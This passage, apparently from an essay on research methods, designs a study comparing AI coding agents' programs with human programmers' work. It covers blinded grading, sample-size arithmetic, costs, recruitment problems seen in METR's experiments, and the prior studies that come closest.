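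Splitting the tasks by whether a computer can score them would test Karpathy's account of where models do well, which the popular claim leaves out. The study should also include different kinds of later change. In the experiments by Patel and colleagues, building on agents' code lowered performance by an average of about 4 percentage points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring, so a study that used only bug fixes would understate the problem.

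The graders need checking too. Some pairs should contain two human programs, and two graders should judge some of the same pairs independently, to show how often competent people agree. Two human raters working for Rahman and colleagues reached an agreement score of only 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, on the simpler question of why somebody had changed a piece of code. After choosing, graders should also guess which program the agent wrote.

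Imperfect grading makes differences in quality look smaller. Suppose the agent's program is better in 70% of pairs, and graders recognise the better program 75% of the time. They would then choose the agent's program in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of pairs.

### How many pairs

If the agent and the person are equally good, graders should prefer each about half the time. Say that the study should be able to detect a true preference of 60%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that does. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations of a bell curve. The number of pairs is

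n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The first term in the brackets accounts for chance variation when there is no difference, and the second accounts for it when there is one. With 194 pairs, two equally good authors would win 97 each on average, and the agent would need roughly 111 wins for a significant result. Smaller differences take many more pairs to detect. A true preference of 55% would need about 780 pairs, compared with about 47 for 70%.

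That figure is for one comparison, but testing the popular claim takes two. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding when the claim is true, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. Raising that joint chance to 80% takes about 254 pairs for each comparison.

The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a task, a quirk of that task affects all of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pairs per task and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With four pairs per task and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 194 pairs become 311, spread over 78 tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' data, ignoring such clustering made the margins of error about 50 times too narrow.

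Graders should have to pick a winner, or the study should count ties separately. Perrett and colleagues quote a result from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, on which ChatGPT 5.2 performed "at or above" the level of human workers 74.9% of the time. That figure includes ties, so the model may have won fewer than three-quarters of the comparisons. If it won half and tied a quarter, it would score 75%, but the people would score 50% by the same rule.

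Measuring success on the later change requires larger groups, because each program gives only a success or a failure. With 194 programs per group, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points, such as 57% against 43%. Most of the gaps that Patel and colleagues found were smaller. Agents could make most of the later changes, since they are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and people could make a smaller number to check whether they run into the same problems as the agents.

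### What each result would mean

Before starting, the organisers should say which results would count against the claim. In the table, "about even" means that the whole margin of error lies between 40% and 60%. A result of exactly 50% from 194 independent pairs would qualify, since its margin is 43–57%.

| Routine tasks: agent against typical professionals | Specialist tasks: agent against specialists | Conclusion |
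|---|---|---|
| Graders prefer the agent | Graders prefer the specialists | The claim is right |
| Graders prefer the agent | About even, or graders prefer the agent | Models have caught up in narrow domains |
| About even, or graders prefer the professionals | Graders prefer the specialists | Models have no lead on routine code |
| About even, or graders prefer the professionals | About even, or graders prefer the agent | Both halves of the claim are wrong |

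The other two comparisons would explain the result. If specialists also beat the agent on routine tasks, their advantage comes from general skill and care as well as domain knowledge. If the agent beats typical professionals on specialist tasks, a firm without a specialist should use the agent for them, even when a specialist would do better.

The results could also be mixed. The agent might beat specialists on tasks that a computer can score and lose on the rest. That would support Karpathy's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work over the one between routine and expert work, but testing it properly would take a full sample for each type of task. Or graders might prefer the agent's programs even though later changes to them fail more often. The verdict would then differ for a script and a library.

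### Expensive specialists and changing models

If a routine task takes an hour and a specialist task takes four, the two groups of people would need (1 + 4) × 2 × 194 hours, or 1,940, for 194 pairs in each cell. At $150 an hour, which METR (2026) paid programmers in an earlier experiment, that comes to $291,000, not counting grading or later changes. Leading database engineers might want more, and money may not attract people who already have interesting work.

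A large study also takes long enough for the models to change. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment on maintainability in late 2024, and by the time they published the results in July 2025, coding agents were replacing the assistants they had tested. The organisers can use one version of a model throughout, but the results will apply to a model that many programmers have stopped using.

A better plan is to keep the human programs and compare each new model with them. The programs will still be good examples of human work in two years, and the organisers would pay only to run each model and grade the pairs. This works only if the tasks stay secret, which is difficult. An agent that runs on a company's servers sends the task to that company, so the organisers would need the company to agree not to keep the data or train on it. They should also hold back some tasks for later models.

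### Programmers who will not work without AI

Ordinary programmers willing to work without AI may soon be the hardest participants to recruit for a study. METR ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on speed. In the first experiment, in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that experienced open-source developers brought, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began the second in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

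By February 2026, METR considered the new data unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

In the raw results, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would benefit most were missing from the data.

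METR says it did repeat its study, but many developers and tasks were missing in ways that skewed the sample, partly because it had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstated this, reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

A study of quality would have the same problem, and the direction of the bias is harder to predict. People willing to work by hand may be unusually skilled at it, which would make the human code look too good, or they may have fallen behind on tools in general. The organisers should record how often each person uses AI at work, and report how many people declined to take part and why.

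METR lists several changes that might help, including higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and giving everyone a fixed task. A fixed task suits a study of quality well because developers can't hold back the tasks they would rather give to an agent. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also avoid that problem, but METR expects it would make people even more selective about joining.

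The study could also add a group of typical professionals who work with AI as they normally do. This group would be easy to recruit and closer to real work. It would show what a person adds to a model, which many employers probably care about more. It could not show whether a model is better than the average programmer, because both sides of the comparison would use AI.

Only human code from before 2022 was certainly written without help from a modern model. The 2016 statistics entries and the 2021 student games are useful for that reason, and no more such code can be produced. They are weaker as comparisons because a model may have seen the tasks or similar solutions in training. Borg and colleagues wrote that their study might be one of the last with a large sample of developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected.

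### The studies that come closest

Several studies already use parts of this design. In one early example, *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (2024), markers graded university physics coding coursework without knowing whether a student or a model had written it. The table shows what the closest studies would contribute and what they leave out.

| Study | What it has | What it lacks |
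|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Mostly professionals, random assignment, and later changes by other people | Agents working alone, specialists, more than one program |
| METR's maintainer reviews | Blinded grading by specialists, with human patches for comparison | People and models working under the same conditions |
| Perrett and colleagues | The same instructions for both sides, known answers, and the size of errors | Typical programmers, more than one model, more than one assignment |
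| Patel and colleagues | The same later task on both versions, repeated at scale | People making the later changes |
| *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* | Blinded marking of the same coursework | Professionals and current models |

The last gap in the study by Patel and colleagues is probably the easiest to fill. They left out human participants because they would have had to recruit many developers, and suggested including them for a smaller, selected set of tasks. Borg and colleagues found that, in 2024 at least, professionals would volunteer to extend someone else's program without AI. Repeating their second phase with code that a current agent wrote alone would test how well developers can maintain the agent's work, and would need no specialists.
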